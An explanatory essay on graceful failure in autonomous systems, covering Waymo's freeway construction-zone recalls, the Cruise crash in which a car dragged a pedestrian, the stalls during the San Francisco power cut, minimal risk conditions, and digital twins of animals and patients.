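Waymo reported the first cases to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six entries into construction zones in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars did not recognise signs that closed the entry ramps and drove past them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations responded to closures.

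*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) mentions a couple whose Waymo accelerated through a construction zone in May with police in pursuit. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June its safety board decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver. A recall of such cars usually means a software update, but the first version of the filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, described the remedy only in general terms.

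According to the filing to NHTSA, the software put too much weight on avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. If it did not recognise the zone, it may have treated the cones as scattered obstacles with a gap between them. If it recognised the zone but gave more weight to another hazard, the developers had ranked the dangers badly. The "and/or" leaves open how many cars had each fault.

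The Phoenix cases are hard to attribute mainly to novelty. Ramp closure signs are standard, and the closures were planned in advance, so Waymo could have kept its cars away from those ramps even if their cameras missed the signs. An improvised arrangement of cones beside moving traffic is less predictable, but any company that offers freeway rides should expect roadworks.

Several cars also made the same mistake on the same day. If one human driver misreads a sign, the next may still read it correctly. But cars with the same software are likely to respond to the same scene in the same way, so one unfamiliar road layout can cause a series of failures unless the company notices the first and redirects the rest of the fleet.

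According to the amended filing of 2 July, Waymo started updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority relative to other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detects a possible construction zone, and Waymo gave its remote staff more ways to help in such cases. But the slowdown can't help if the software confidently misreads the scene and doesn't detect a possible construction zone.

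Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the later recall documents that cars entered closed lanes another eight times between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted by Wilkins. On 9 November, three more cars entered freeway lanes closed off with cones.

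California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates this to 5 November, before the update. The recall documents date the same event to 9 November, which seems more likely because KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, published on 17 November, puts it in the previous week. If the later date is right, the update did not prevent the kind of failure it was meant to reduce.

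The day after the Highway 101 entries, according to Rivers, another Waymo came up behind a police traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so people can clear debris or an accident ahead. The Waymo moved to overtake and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

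In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan compares this with his own first traffic break, soon after he moved to California. He didn't know what the police were doing, but he failed gracefully by slowing down and staying behind them.

Of all these incidents, the traffic break was probably the least familiar to the software. Traffic breaks are uncommon, and no sign or road marking explains them. Outsiders can't tell whether Waymo had trained its software on such manoeuvres, but the car behaved as if it were passing ordinary slow traffic. It failed to recognise the traffic break and showed no hesitation that could have triggered a fallback. A design error may also have contributed, because a simple rule against overtaking police cars with flashing lights would have covered this case. The June update improved the response to emergency vehicles, but the filing describes that improvement only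 for cars that detect they may be in a construction zone.

### The California order and the November recalls

The DMV restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, barring its driverless cars from all of the state's freeways. The department told KQED that Waymo's freeway operations were "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working, even after earlier restrictions and corrections. The ban remains until Waymo shows that it has dealt with the problem.

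Waymo also stopped freeway driving in its other markets, although the order applied only to California. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the California halt was the company's second there that year.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. Each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet, including cars with fifth-generation systems and cars with sixth-generation ones. The June recall covered fewer vehicles, partly because it left out cars that couldn't drive on freeways without a driver.

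The recall for closed freeway lanes had no final remedy when Rivers wrote about it on 30 November. Until there is one, Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways, which narrows their operational design domain. This protects road workers without requiring the software to recognise anything new. But people at the company restricted the whole fleet after the failures, whereas a car that fails gracefully would have slowed down or stopped before the first cone.

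The other recall concerned intersections where police officers direct traffic by hand. A car could recognize an officer's signal and stop correctly, but then start moving again before the officer waved it on. Waymo had corrected this in a software update before it filed the recall.

A flood recall in the spring also involved a car that had recognised a hazard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes an empty Waymo that encountered a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April. Its software detected that the water might be impassable and slowed the car, but did not stop it. Better detection alone would not have prevented this failure, because the fallback of slowing down was inadequate for the danger.

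### Waymo's reply and its crash rate

Waymo said the June recall resulted from "an area of improvement" that it had identified itself. It told Engadget that it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily (*Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). In November it called the two new recalls "standard steps" in testing and refining its technology. A spokesperson told Paoletto (2026) that the incidents on Highway 101 had caused no injuries or collisions (*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The recall documents report none for any of the eleven entries between 1 October and 9 November.

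Waymo's broader defence is that its cars make roads safer. Its latest comparison, published in September 2026 and cited by Rivers, found that they are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance. Four years earlier, an early version of Liu and Feng's paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), had described self-driving cars as still significantly less safe than human drivers.

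A low crash rate is compatible with the DMV's concern. The comparison counts only crashes, so it misses a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone. It also averages over all of Waymo's driving, most of which is not near road workers on freeways. Because a self-driving car is never drunk or distracted, it could be much safer than a human driver at ordinary junctions but still be more dangerous in a closed lane.

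Eleven entries without a collision are also too few to show that such entries are fairly harmless. If each entry independently had a 20 per cent chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 9 per cent chance of seeing none in eleven. The true risk may be far lower, but Waymo can't responsibly let its cars enter more construction zones to measure it.

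## Self-driving cars whose fallback caused harm

In the Tempe crash and Waymo's freeway incidents, the cars fell back too late, too weakly or not at all. Two other failures, both in San Francisco, began after the fallback had started. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged an injured woman while pulling over. In December 2025 Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic signals to wait for advice, and some blocked an ambulance and fire crews.

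### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car that can't continue its trip should reach a minimal risk condition. The term comes from J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation and is published by the engineering association SAE International. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) points out that, despite the name, the remaining risk need not be the lowest available. J3016 describes only a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and SAE states that safety is outside the document's scope.

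A car may begin its fallback manoeuvre after a malfunction, a collision or leaving its operational design domain, although Hodge and colleagues note that the car can't easily recognise that it has left the domain in complex surroundings. It then has to stop where it is or move out of traffic first. Cruise ranked malfunctions by how much driving ability the car had left. If a fault reduced performance, the car pulled over. If the car lost part of its main driving functions, it slowed gradually while steering away from places such as junctions. It stopped quickly in its own lane only if it lost those functions completely. Preferring to pull over makes sense for mechanical and computer faults, because a car stopped in traffic is an obstacle, but the car must perceive its surroundings well enough to find a clear path to the kerb.

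Remote staff can help with some of these decisions. When a Waymo car is unsure how to proceed, it automatically contacts a remote team for advice, but the operator does not take control of it (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). The law professor Bryant Walker Smith questions whether a car that waits for this advice in a traffic lane has reached a minimal risk condition. Under J3016, a level 4 car handles its own fallback, while a level 3 car needs a person ready to take over. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith writes that a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not. He has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to the definition.

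New international rules use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), a UN forum adopted the first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on 30 July, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them object within six months. The basic requirement is that the car must reach the mitigated risk condition by itself if nobody is available to take over, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT.

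In April, before the forum's vote, SAE found that the draft required companies to report a car that failed to reach the condition, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other road users on the way (SAE's *ADS*, 2026). SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed clarifying that every system must aim to stop in a safe location after leaving its design domain.

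A car may also fail to identify what has happened to it, such as what it has just hit. J3016's definition describes an end state, so it does not settle whether such a car should stay put or pull over. The UN regulation requires manufacturers to demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, so the manufacturer has to decide what the car should do and justify that decision.

### The Cruise crash

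Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024) includes a technical crash review that Cruise commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent. On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's when the Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h. The impact threw her onto the Nissan and then into the Cruise car's lane, where she landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car hit her at about 30 km/h.

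Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely only by starting to brake the moment she landed, and that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman is more critical of the software, which had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but checked such paths only for conflicts with the car's own route. It therefore did not slow the car in response to the danger in the next lane.

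Cruise's software estimated the severity of an impact from the type of object and the part of the car it had struck. Just before the collision, the software lost track of the woman and registered only "occupied space" ahead. This did not affect the car's response after the collision, because the software treated every object as a vulnerable person unless it was a motor vehicle or similarly large. Uber's software was less cautious with unknown objects, which it assumed would stay where they were.

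The trouble arose because the software misjudged the location of the impact, which it inferred from the woman's last tracked position. She was so close to the car that its lidars, which measure distance with lasers, could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

The software would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact. It classified this collision as a side impact, which it ranked as less severe, so it selected an "outermost lane stop", a manoeuvre Cruise had designed to reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, and the software did not treat the position as a valid stopping place.

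The car came to a halt 1.78 seconds after the impact and moved off again a twentieth of a second later, with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them, and it never recognised that a person was underneath. Her body resisted the car's movement and made a front wheel spin. Two seconds later, the mismatch between the wheel speeds registered as a possible fault in the car's movement and triggered a different fallback, meant for a car that can no longer drive properly. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

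Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The fallback ran as Cruise had designed it, but two of its inputs were wrong. If the software had located the impact correctly, the car would have made an emergency stop. If the map had been correct, the car would probably have stayed where it was, because it was already in an acceptable place.

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, when it was already pulling over. One of them later recalled seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Someone who could have recognised the situation was therefore available almost immediately, but the car did not wait for advice. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

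Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote staff after any collision it detects, and should not move until it knows where everyone is, including anyone under the car. He suspects that public criticism of robotaxis blocking streets encouraged Cruise to clear the lane quickly, but the case for waiting doesn't depend on this. Suppose dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute. If a minute's wait would prevent it, the car should wait whenever the chance that someone is underneath is above 1 in 10,000. The chance is surely higher when the car has just hit something its software treats as a person.

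The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023 and accused the company of failing to disclose the pullover. Two weeks later Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. NHTSA's *Investigation* (2025) quotes the recall, which describes the defect as a pullover "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response", for instance after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground. Cruise also said the updated software would have kept the car stationary in this crash. Like Uber's update after Tempe, the update corrected a failure the company already understood. Cruise had ceased operations by the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025.

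### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote operator a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

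The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides in driverless cars, asked Waymo for an explanation. Waymo (2026) replied that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble with the dark signals. At about 5 p.m. the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual. Operators took longer to answer, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

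Over the eleven hours, the company recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. A single car could stop several times, though some news reports mistook this figure for the number of cars. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo does not attribute all the stops to dark signals, since some cars were stuck in traffic. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the basic rule for a single junction usually worked.

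The stops still caused harm. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine's route to a burning building, and firefighters had to move a third car to make room at the substation where the power cut began. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

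The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, though it acknowledges that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, a step that prevents new trips but does not free a car already waiting in a junction.

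### When a whole fleet falls back at once

The number of requests mattered because all the cars depended on the same remote staff. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide in March. Suppose all 70 are on duty, each answer takes a minute, and each car asks for help once an hour on average. The fleet then makes about 50 requests a minute. If the cars ask independently, the number will usually be between 36 and 64, which 70 operators can handle.

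Now suppose that a power cut makes 800 of the cars each ask for help every ten minutes. Those cars alone make 80 requests a minute, and the whole fleet makes about 117. The queue initially grows by 47 cars a minute. A waiting car makes no new requests, which eventually limits the queue, but it may block other cars and cause them to ask for help. Smith, who had seen robotaxis block one another, suggested before Waymo published its explanation that poor queue management could make the delays keep growing.

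These numbers are only an illustration. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars in operation, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The illustration still shows why a fallback can work in thousands of separate cases but fail when they happen at the same time. Each car had a familiar input, a dark traffic signal, but the number of cars that needed an answer at once was unfamiliar, and no car could detect that from its own cameras.

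Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That is fair to the extent that the cars followed their instructions. But waiting for an answer is safe only if the answer comes quickly, so the software's designers also had to consider how many cars might be waiting. There had been a smaller warning in June 2025, when, according to SFMTA, dispatchers handling another emergency spent 38 minutes on calls to Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response.

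Waymo has since made two main changes. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise, so they can respond sooner. The company can also mark a region as having a power cut to give cars there more context. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said cars at dark signals in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo also told the city that it had trained more hotline staff and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

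Marking the region should reduce the load on remote staff in the next power cut, but it also removes a check that Waymo once considered worthwhile. Some signals in a marked region may still be working, or may come back on before Waymo removes the mark, and a car that misreads one would be less likely to be corrected. The change also applies only to dark signals, so thick smoke or flooded streets could still make hundreds of cars ask for help.

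San Francisco wants the state to require companies to write emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to test those plans in exercises with local agencies. A 2024 California law is narrower. From 1 July 2026, it requires companies to staff a phone line that connects emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds. The line makes it easier to report a stalled car, but the company still needs someone who can move it.

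### Choosing whether to wait or move

The Cruise car moved when it should have waited, and many of Waymo's cars later made the opposite mistake. After the Cruise crash, Koopman advised stopping and letting remote staff assess the scene, which is close to the rule that stalled Waymo's cars. His advice can still be sound for collisions, because they are rare and usually happen one at a time, so a company can respond to each one immediately. Remote confirmation is much less suitable for a problem that affects hundreds of cars at once.

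After a collision, staying still until someone answers requires less perception than pulling over, since the car doesn't have to know which side it was hit on or where the lane ends. In the Cruise crash, a rule to stay put after any contact with a possible person would have prevented the dragging despite both of the software's errors. But staying still can be dangerous on a railway crossing or in the path of an ambulance, and the car has to recognise those places too. One partial remedy is to use evidence that doesn't come from the failing sensors. In the Cruise crash, the wheel speeds revealed a problem that the software had not recognised from the cameras and lidars.

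Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after such a response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could combine the two failures, with injured people on the ground and a whole fleet in trouble at once. Smith adds that if wireless networks fail, the cars can't receive remote help. With only its own sensors, each car would then have to either block an evacuation route or move through a scene it may have misread.

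## Why the same concern applies to digital twins of organisms

Mineault and colleagues ask for graceful failure from digital twins as well as from AI systems such as self-driving cars, even though an error by a simulated rat in a virtual maze harms nobody and a driving error can kill someone. They do so partly because they think digital twins might one day become capable AI systems themselves.

### The argument in the NeuroAI roadmap

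Mineault and colleagues' argument about embodied twins begins with gaps in the data. Researchers can't record all of an animal's neurons at once, so they may miss activity that matters. Recordings also rarely cover every situation an animal could meet or everything it could do. As with self-driving cars, rare but critical situations may be underrepresented, so a twin may fail in ways that nobody anticipated. Since people want safe AI systems to fail gracefully outside their training data, Mineault and colleagues conclude that robustness and good generalisation are critical for embodied twins.

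That conclusion matters for AI safety only if someone might use a twin as an AI system. Imitating human behaviour and then fine-tuning can give language models broad abilities. A twin of a person would imitate brain activity and movement as well. If it were accurate, it might acquire the person's ability to explore the world safely and learn from experience.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already given three reasons to expect detailed brain simulations to be a relatively safe route to general AI: people could understand them, they would share human values, and they would need so much equipment that society could anticipate their arrival. Mineault and colleagues find a flaw in each reason: a simulation that runs much faster than a person may be hard to understand, human motives include aggression and a desire for power, and early simulations could speed up work on later ones. But they argue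 that a simulation only has to be safer than the alternatives.

A digital twin acquires a person's caution only in situations where it still behaves like that person. One property Mineault and colleagues hope to copy is people's ability to cope with unfamiliar situations, where recordings are scarcest. In an emergency unlike anything in its training data, a twin of a careful person would do whatever its network happened to extrapolate. The researchers hope that brain data and a simulated body will steer training towards safe solutions, but they say this premise still needs careful examination.

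Their argument also shifts from failing gracefully to generalising well, which is a separate property. The remedies they propose, such as richer data, causal models and extra training in simulation, would mostly make a twin right more often. In discussing these gaps, they don't explain how an embodied twin would detect that it was outside its training data, or what it should do then.

### Situations that nobody recorded

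Public archives hold roughly 3.3 million neuron-hours of single-neuron recordings from animals, according to Mineault and colleagues. This equals only 330 hours of recording from 10,000 neurons at once. In DANDI, a large public archive, the ten largest datasets contain more than 94 per cent of the neuron-hours, mostly from zebrafish and mice. A twin may therefore learn from many neurons in very few situations.

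The comparison with cars is imperfect because a laboratory records only what the experimenters arrange, so its data may lack quite ordinary situations. A fleet of cars records whatever happens on the road and mainly misses rare events. A mouse with its head fixed under a microscope never digs a burrow or runs from an owl, although wild mice do both regularly. Some of these gaps are also easier to close than the gaps in driving data, since researchers can show a mouse thousands of strange images without endangering anyone, while a carmaker can't arrange real near-misses with pedestrians.

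Unrecorded neurons cause a less visible problem. Suppose a hungry mouse and a well-fed mouse look at the same food, and the recorded part of their visual cortex responds identically, but only the hungry mouse eats. If researchers recorded only hungry mice, the twin will predict that the well-fed mouse will eat too. This is a concept shift, and a detector that examines only the input will miss it because the input looks normal.

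### Correlations mistaken for causes

Mineault and colleagues warn that models fitted to passive recordings can confuse cause and effect. For example, a neuron C might be active half of the time and make two other neurons, A and B, fire. A twin fitted only to recordings of A and B can predict B perfectly from A, and it will pass any test on further recordings of the same kind. If an experimenter then silences A with a laser, B will still fire half of the time because C drives it, but the twin will predict that B stays silent.

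*Validating medical digital twins for clinical decision support* (Vallée, 2026) uses the standard notation for this difference. E[Y | A = a] is the average outcome Y when someone observes that A equals a, and E[Y | do(A = a)] is the average outcome when someone sets A to a. In the example, where 1 means firing and 0 means silence, E[B | A = 0] is 0 but E[B | do(A = 0)] is 0.5.

Researchers often want digital twins for virtual experiments, in which they change one part of the system and see what follows. Such a change can take a twin outside the data it was trained on, even if each individual value appears in that data. For example, the recordings may include many moments when neuron A was silent and many when neuron B fired, but none when both happened together.

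### Drift when each prediction feeds the next

A sensory twin receives a new, real stimulus for every prediction, but an embodied twin partly creates its own inputs. If an embodied twin places a paw slightly wrong, its next visual and touch inputs are also slightly wrong.

Robotics researchers know this problem from imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how small errors lead the learner into states the expert rarely visited, where it makes more errors and moves even further from the expert's behavior.

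If a twin has a 1 per cent chance at each step of entering a state outside its training distribution, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. At 20 milliseconds per step, 100 steps simulate two seconds of the organism's life.

How much this matters depends on whether the twin can return to familiar states. In a run of 100 steps, a twin that always recovers by the next step spends on average about one step among unfamiliar states, while a twin that never recovers spends about 37. For a twin that can't recover, doubling the run from 10 steps to 20 nearly quadruples the time spent among unfamiliar states, from about half a step to about two.

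*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the general result for a learner that simply copies recorded actions. If its error rate is ε per step on the expert's own states, its total error over T steps can grow in proportion to T²ε in the worst case, instead of Tε. In the easy case, the model can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, and enough data reduce ε to zero. The common benchmarks of the time were all easy cases, which may have made copying look more reliable than it is. A twin is unlikely to be an easy case if its data cover only some of the neurons that control the animal.

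The problem can be worse when movements are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the system being controlled is stable. For example, an error of 0.1 millimetres that grows by 5 per cent per step reaches about 13 millimetres after 100 steps. The instability comes from feedback between the system and an imperfect imitator. Expert data that cover enough situations prevent this growth even in unstable systems, so gaps in the recordings do more harm to an embodied twin than to a sensory one. In *Stable-BC*, Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues (2024) instead train a robot's controller so that its behaviour returns towards the recorded examples.

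Ordinary tests can miss drift altogether. If researchers give a twin the animal's true state before each prediction, they correct its errors at every step and never see them accumulate. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) makes the same point about driving software, where tests on recorded data can't reveal failures that arise only when the software's actions affect its next inputs.

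Even an excellent twin would diverge somewhat from the real animal. Mineault and colleagues note that nervous systems may operate close to chaos, where tiny differences grow quickly, so a simulated animal may diverge from the real one much as a weather forecast diverges from the weather. They also say that there is no mathematically precise theory of how stable such simulations are. Researchers therefore can't calculate beforehand how long they can trust a run, and have to find out by comparing it with real animals.

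### Virtual bodies in virtual worlds

A simulator adds its own errors because it never reproduces the real world exactly. Rats rely heavily on their whiskers, but Mineault and colleagues report that tracking whiskers requires high-speed video or special optical equipment, and that the forces at the base of each whisker are even harder to measure in a freely moving animal. Smell is also difficult to simulate. A virtual rat may therefore receive inputs that the real rat never had, even in a careful copy of the real rat's cage.

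Developers can train the twin further in the simulator, for instance by rewarding it for completing tasks that the recordings lack. This could make the twin more capable, but it weakens the original case for its safety. The more the twin's behaviour comes from rewards that developers chose, the less reason there is to expect it to act like the animal or person it copies. The twin could also learn an unintended goal, as the CoinRun agents did.

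### What graceful failure could mean for a twin

Graceful failure in a digital twin could mean that its error grows slowly. Suppose a simulated paw is 1 millimetre from the real one after a second and 3 millimetres away after ten seconds. A researcher could still use the first few seconds of the simulation. If the error jumps from 1 millimetre to 50 without warning, even the early part of the simulation is hard to trust, because nobody knows when the jump will happen.

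Graceful failure could also mean that the twin reports its uncertainty, which has to grow as errors accumulate over a simulation. If each step adds an independent random error with a typical size of 0.1 millimetres, the typical error after 100 steps is 0.1 × √100, or 1 millimetre. A twin that reports only the uncertainty of its latest step would still give a margin of 0.1 millimetres. If earlier errors cause further errors, as in imitation learning, even a margin of 1 millimetre is too small.

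A third possibility is that the simulated animal stops matching the individual it copies but still behaves like a real animal of its species. Mineault and colleagues describe a test of whether a virtual beaver does the sort of things beavers do, without requiring it to do what one particular beaver did. A twin that no longer matches its rat but still walks, sniffs and grooms would fail gracefully in this sense.

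However, plausible behaviour can hide uncertainty that a simulation should report. If a digital twin of one rat behaves like a different but realistic rat, it fails silently for anyone who wants to know what the original would have done. The weather model that turned impossible temperature maps into ordinary-looking forecasts failed in the same way. Vallée calls the medical version a "model-induced illusion", in which a twin's output is physiologically plausible and seems well calibrated but misleads a doctor about what a treatment would do. A plausible simulation therefore also needs a separate signal to show when it no longer follows its original.

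A deeper difficulty is that animals make mistakes too, and an accurate twin has to reproduce them. A twin is wrong whenever its behavior differs from the animal's. Birds fly into windows, for example, and a twin that avoided the glass would be a safer controller for a drone but a less accurate model of the bird. Similarly, if a stimulus is new to both a mouse and its twin, the correct prediction may be that the mouse panics.

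Mineault and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they write that replicating a human brain would reproduce its weaknesses along with its strengths. They propose copying only selected properties, such as robust perception and cooperation. That is sensible for building safe AI, but it gives up the clearest standard for judging a twin, which is whether it matches recordings of the animal. If developers decide that a twin should not copy a certain mistake, they have to define the right response in that situation themselves.

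### What it costs to withhold a prediction

Under the earlier threshold rule, a twin should offer a prediction only when the prediction's chance of being right is above c, the value of falling back, which depends on what people use the twin for.

In basic research, c is often high. Mineault and colleagues expect virtual experiments to generate hypotheses, which researchers can then test on animals. If a twin declines to predict how a mouse will respond to an image, the researchers can do the experiment or choose another image, which may delay them by a few days. A silent error causes a similar delay if they check the prediction, but does much more harm if they publish the simulated result and other laboratories build on it.

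A twin that acts as an agent has to do something at every moment, so declining to predict isn't enough. Copying the animal's response to danger may not help, since a frightened rat may freeze or bolt, and neither is reliably safe for a robot carrying a heavy load. Like the driverless cars, such a twin would need a prepared safe action and a way to recognise when to use it. The virtual rats and flies that Mineault and colleagues describe exist only in simulators, where the researchers can stop the program. The comparison with cars is close only if someone puts a twin in control of a machine or lets it make decisions that affect people.

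### Twins of patients

Medicine is much nearer to that point. The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) defines a digital twin more narrowly than neuroscientists usually do. The twin must receive new data from its physical counterpart, make predictions, and inform decisions that change the counterpart. This definition excludes a network fitted once to a mouse's visual cortex, but includes a model that recommends an insulin dose, receives the patient's next glucose reading and adjusts itself.

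These updates should limit drift, since each measurement pulls the twin back towards the patient, but they can also introduce it. Vallée explains that the updating rule relies on assumptions, such as how noisy or delayed the measurements are. If an assumption is slightly wrong, small biases can accumulate until the twin no longer describes the patient, even though its predictions are still consistent and confident. Its short-term predictions may remain acceptable while treatment stays the same, then become unreliable when treatment changes. In intensive care, for example, a twin that recommends insulin has to stay reliable when doctors change a patient's nutrition or start steroids.

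The National Academies warn that a physical twin, such as a patient's body, may enter states far from those the digital twin's developers envisioned, and say that a digital twin's output needs to include its level of confidence. They add that decisions may concern rare events, such as adverse treatment outcomes, and that clinicians may have to decide within minutes or hours.

Withholding a recommendation is harder here than in research. If the insulin twin doesn't recommend a dose, a nurse still has to decide how much to give, if any. The hospital's standard protocol is an obvious fallback, provided that staff still know how to use it and the twin flags uncertain cases early enough. *From digital twins to clinically trustworthy twins* suggests constraining each patient's predictions with data on the wider population, such as how often a disease occurs and how it usually progresses. This resembles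 TrustMix's default and has the same weakness, because the average may be wrong for a patient who differs from it in a relevant way.

Correlations can cause more dangerous errors in a patient's twin than in a laboratory model. Vallée gives the example of an aggressive treatment that doctors mostly reserve for the sickest patients. Suppose it reduces deaths from 50 to 40 per cent among severe cases and from 10 to 5 per cent among mild ones. If 90 per cent of treated patients but only 10 per cent of untreated ones are severe cases, 36.5 per cent of treated patients die, compared with 14 per cent of the others. A twin that has no record of severity would predict these death rates accurately but wrongly show that the treatment increases deaths. Nobody can check that result on an individual patient, because a patient can't both receive the treatment and go without it.

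Vallée sums up the danger in a formula for what he calls epistemic risk:

R = E[Δ(π_T, π*)] + λE[Conf(T) × Wrong(T)].

The first term measures how far the twin's treatment policy, π_T, departs from a policy based on correct causal reasoning, π*. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises the twin for being confident when it is wrong. If two twins are each wrong in 10 per cent of cases, but one is 95 per cent confident in those cases and the other only 55 per cent, the second term is 0.095λ for one and 0.055λ for the other. Vallée intends the formula as a reminder, not a practical measure, since nobody knows π*. Still, it shows why doctors should prefer the twin that is less confident when it is wrong, even if both are equally accurate.

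Engineers can sometimes fill gaps in their data with physical laws. A car's stopping distance follows from its speed and the friction of the road, even on a road that isn't in the data. The National Academies advise putting a mathematical model at the core of a twin that must predict far beyond its data. But *Challenges and opportunities in uncertainty quantification for healthcare and biological systems* points out that biology has relatively few such laws, mostly for movement and the flow of fluids. A simulation of blood flow can use these laws, but a twin that predicts how a tumour or a brain will respond has less to rely on when it goes beyond its data.

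### Guidance on patient twins

Vallée proposes that every twin used to choose treatments come with a statement of its limits. The statement would list the patients, treatments and time spans for which developers have tested the twin, and explain how the twin expresses uncertainty and when it is known to fail. Such a statement resembles a car's operational design domain and has a similar weakness, because Vallée makes clinicians responsible for judging whether a patient falls within the tested limits, just as Uber relied on its operators to judge the weather. Clinicians can easily check a patient's age but may find it harder to check for an unusual metabolism.

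So far, regulators have covered only parts of the problem. The FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices in the US, has guidance on judging the credibility of simulations in medical devices, but it applies to models built from scientific principles and excludes those that rest on data alone, such as a purely learned twin. FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026) includes machine learning and recommends that developers match their checks to a model's risk, which combines its influence on a decision with the consequences of a wrong one. A twin would need the strictest checks if it were the only basis for a decision in which a mistake could be dangerous. However, this guidance covers drug development, not decisions at a patient's bedside.

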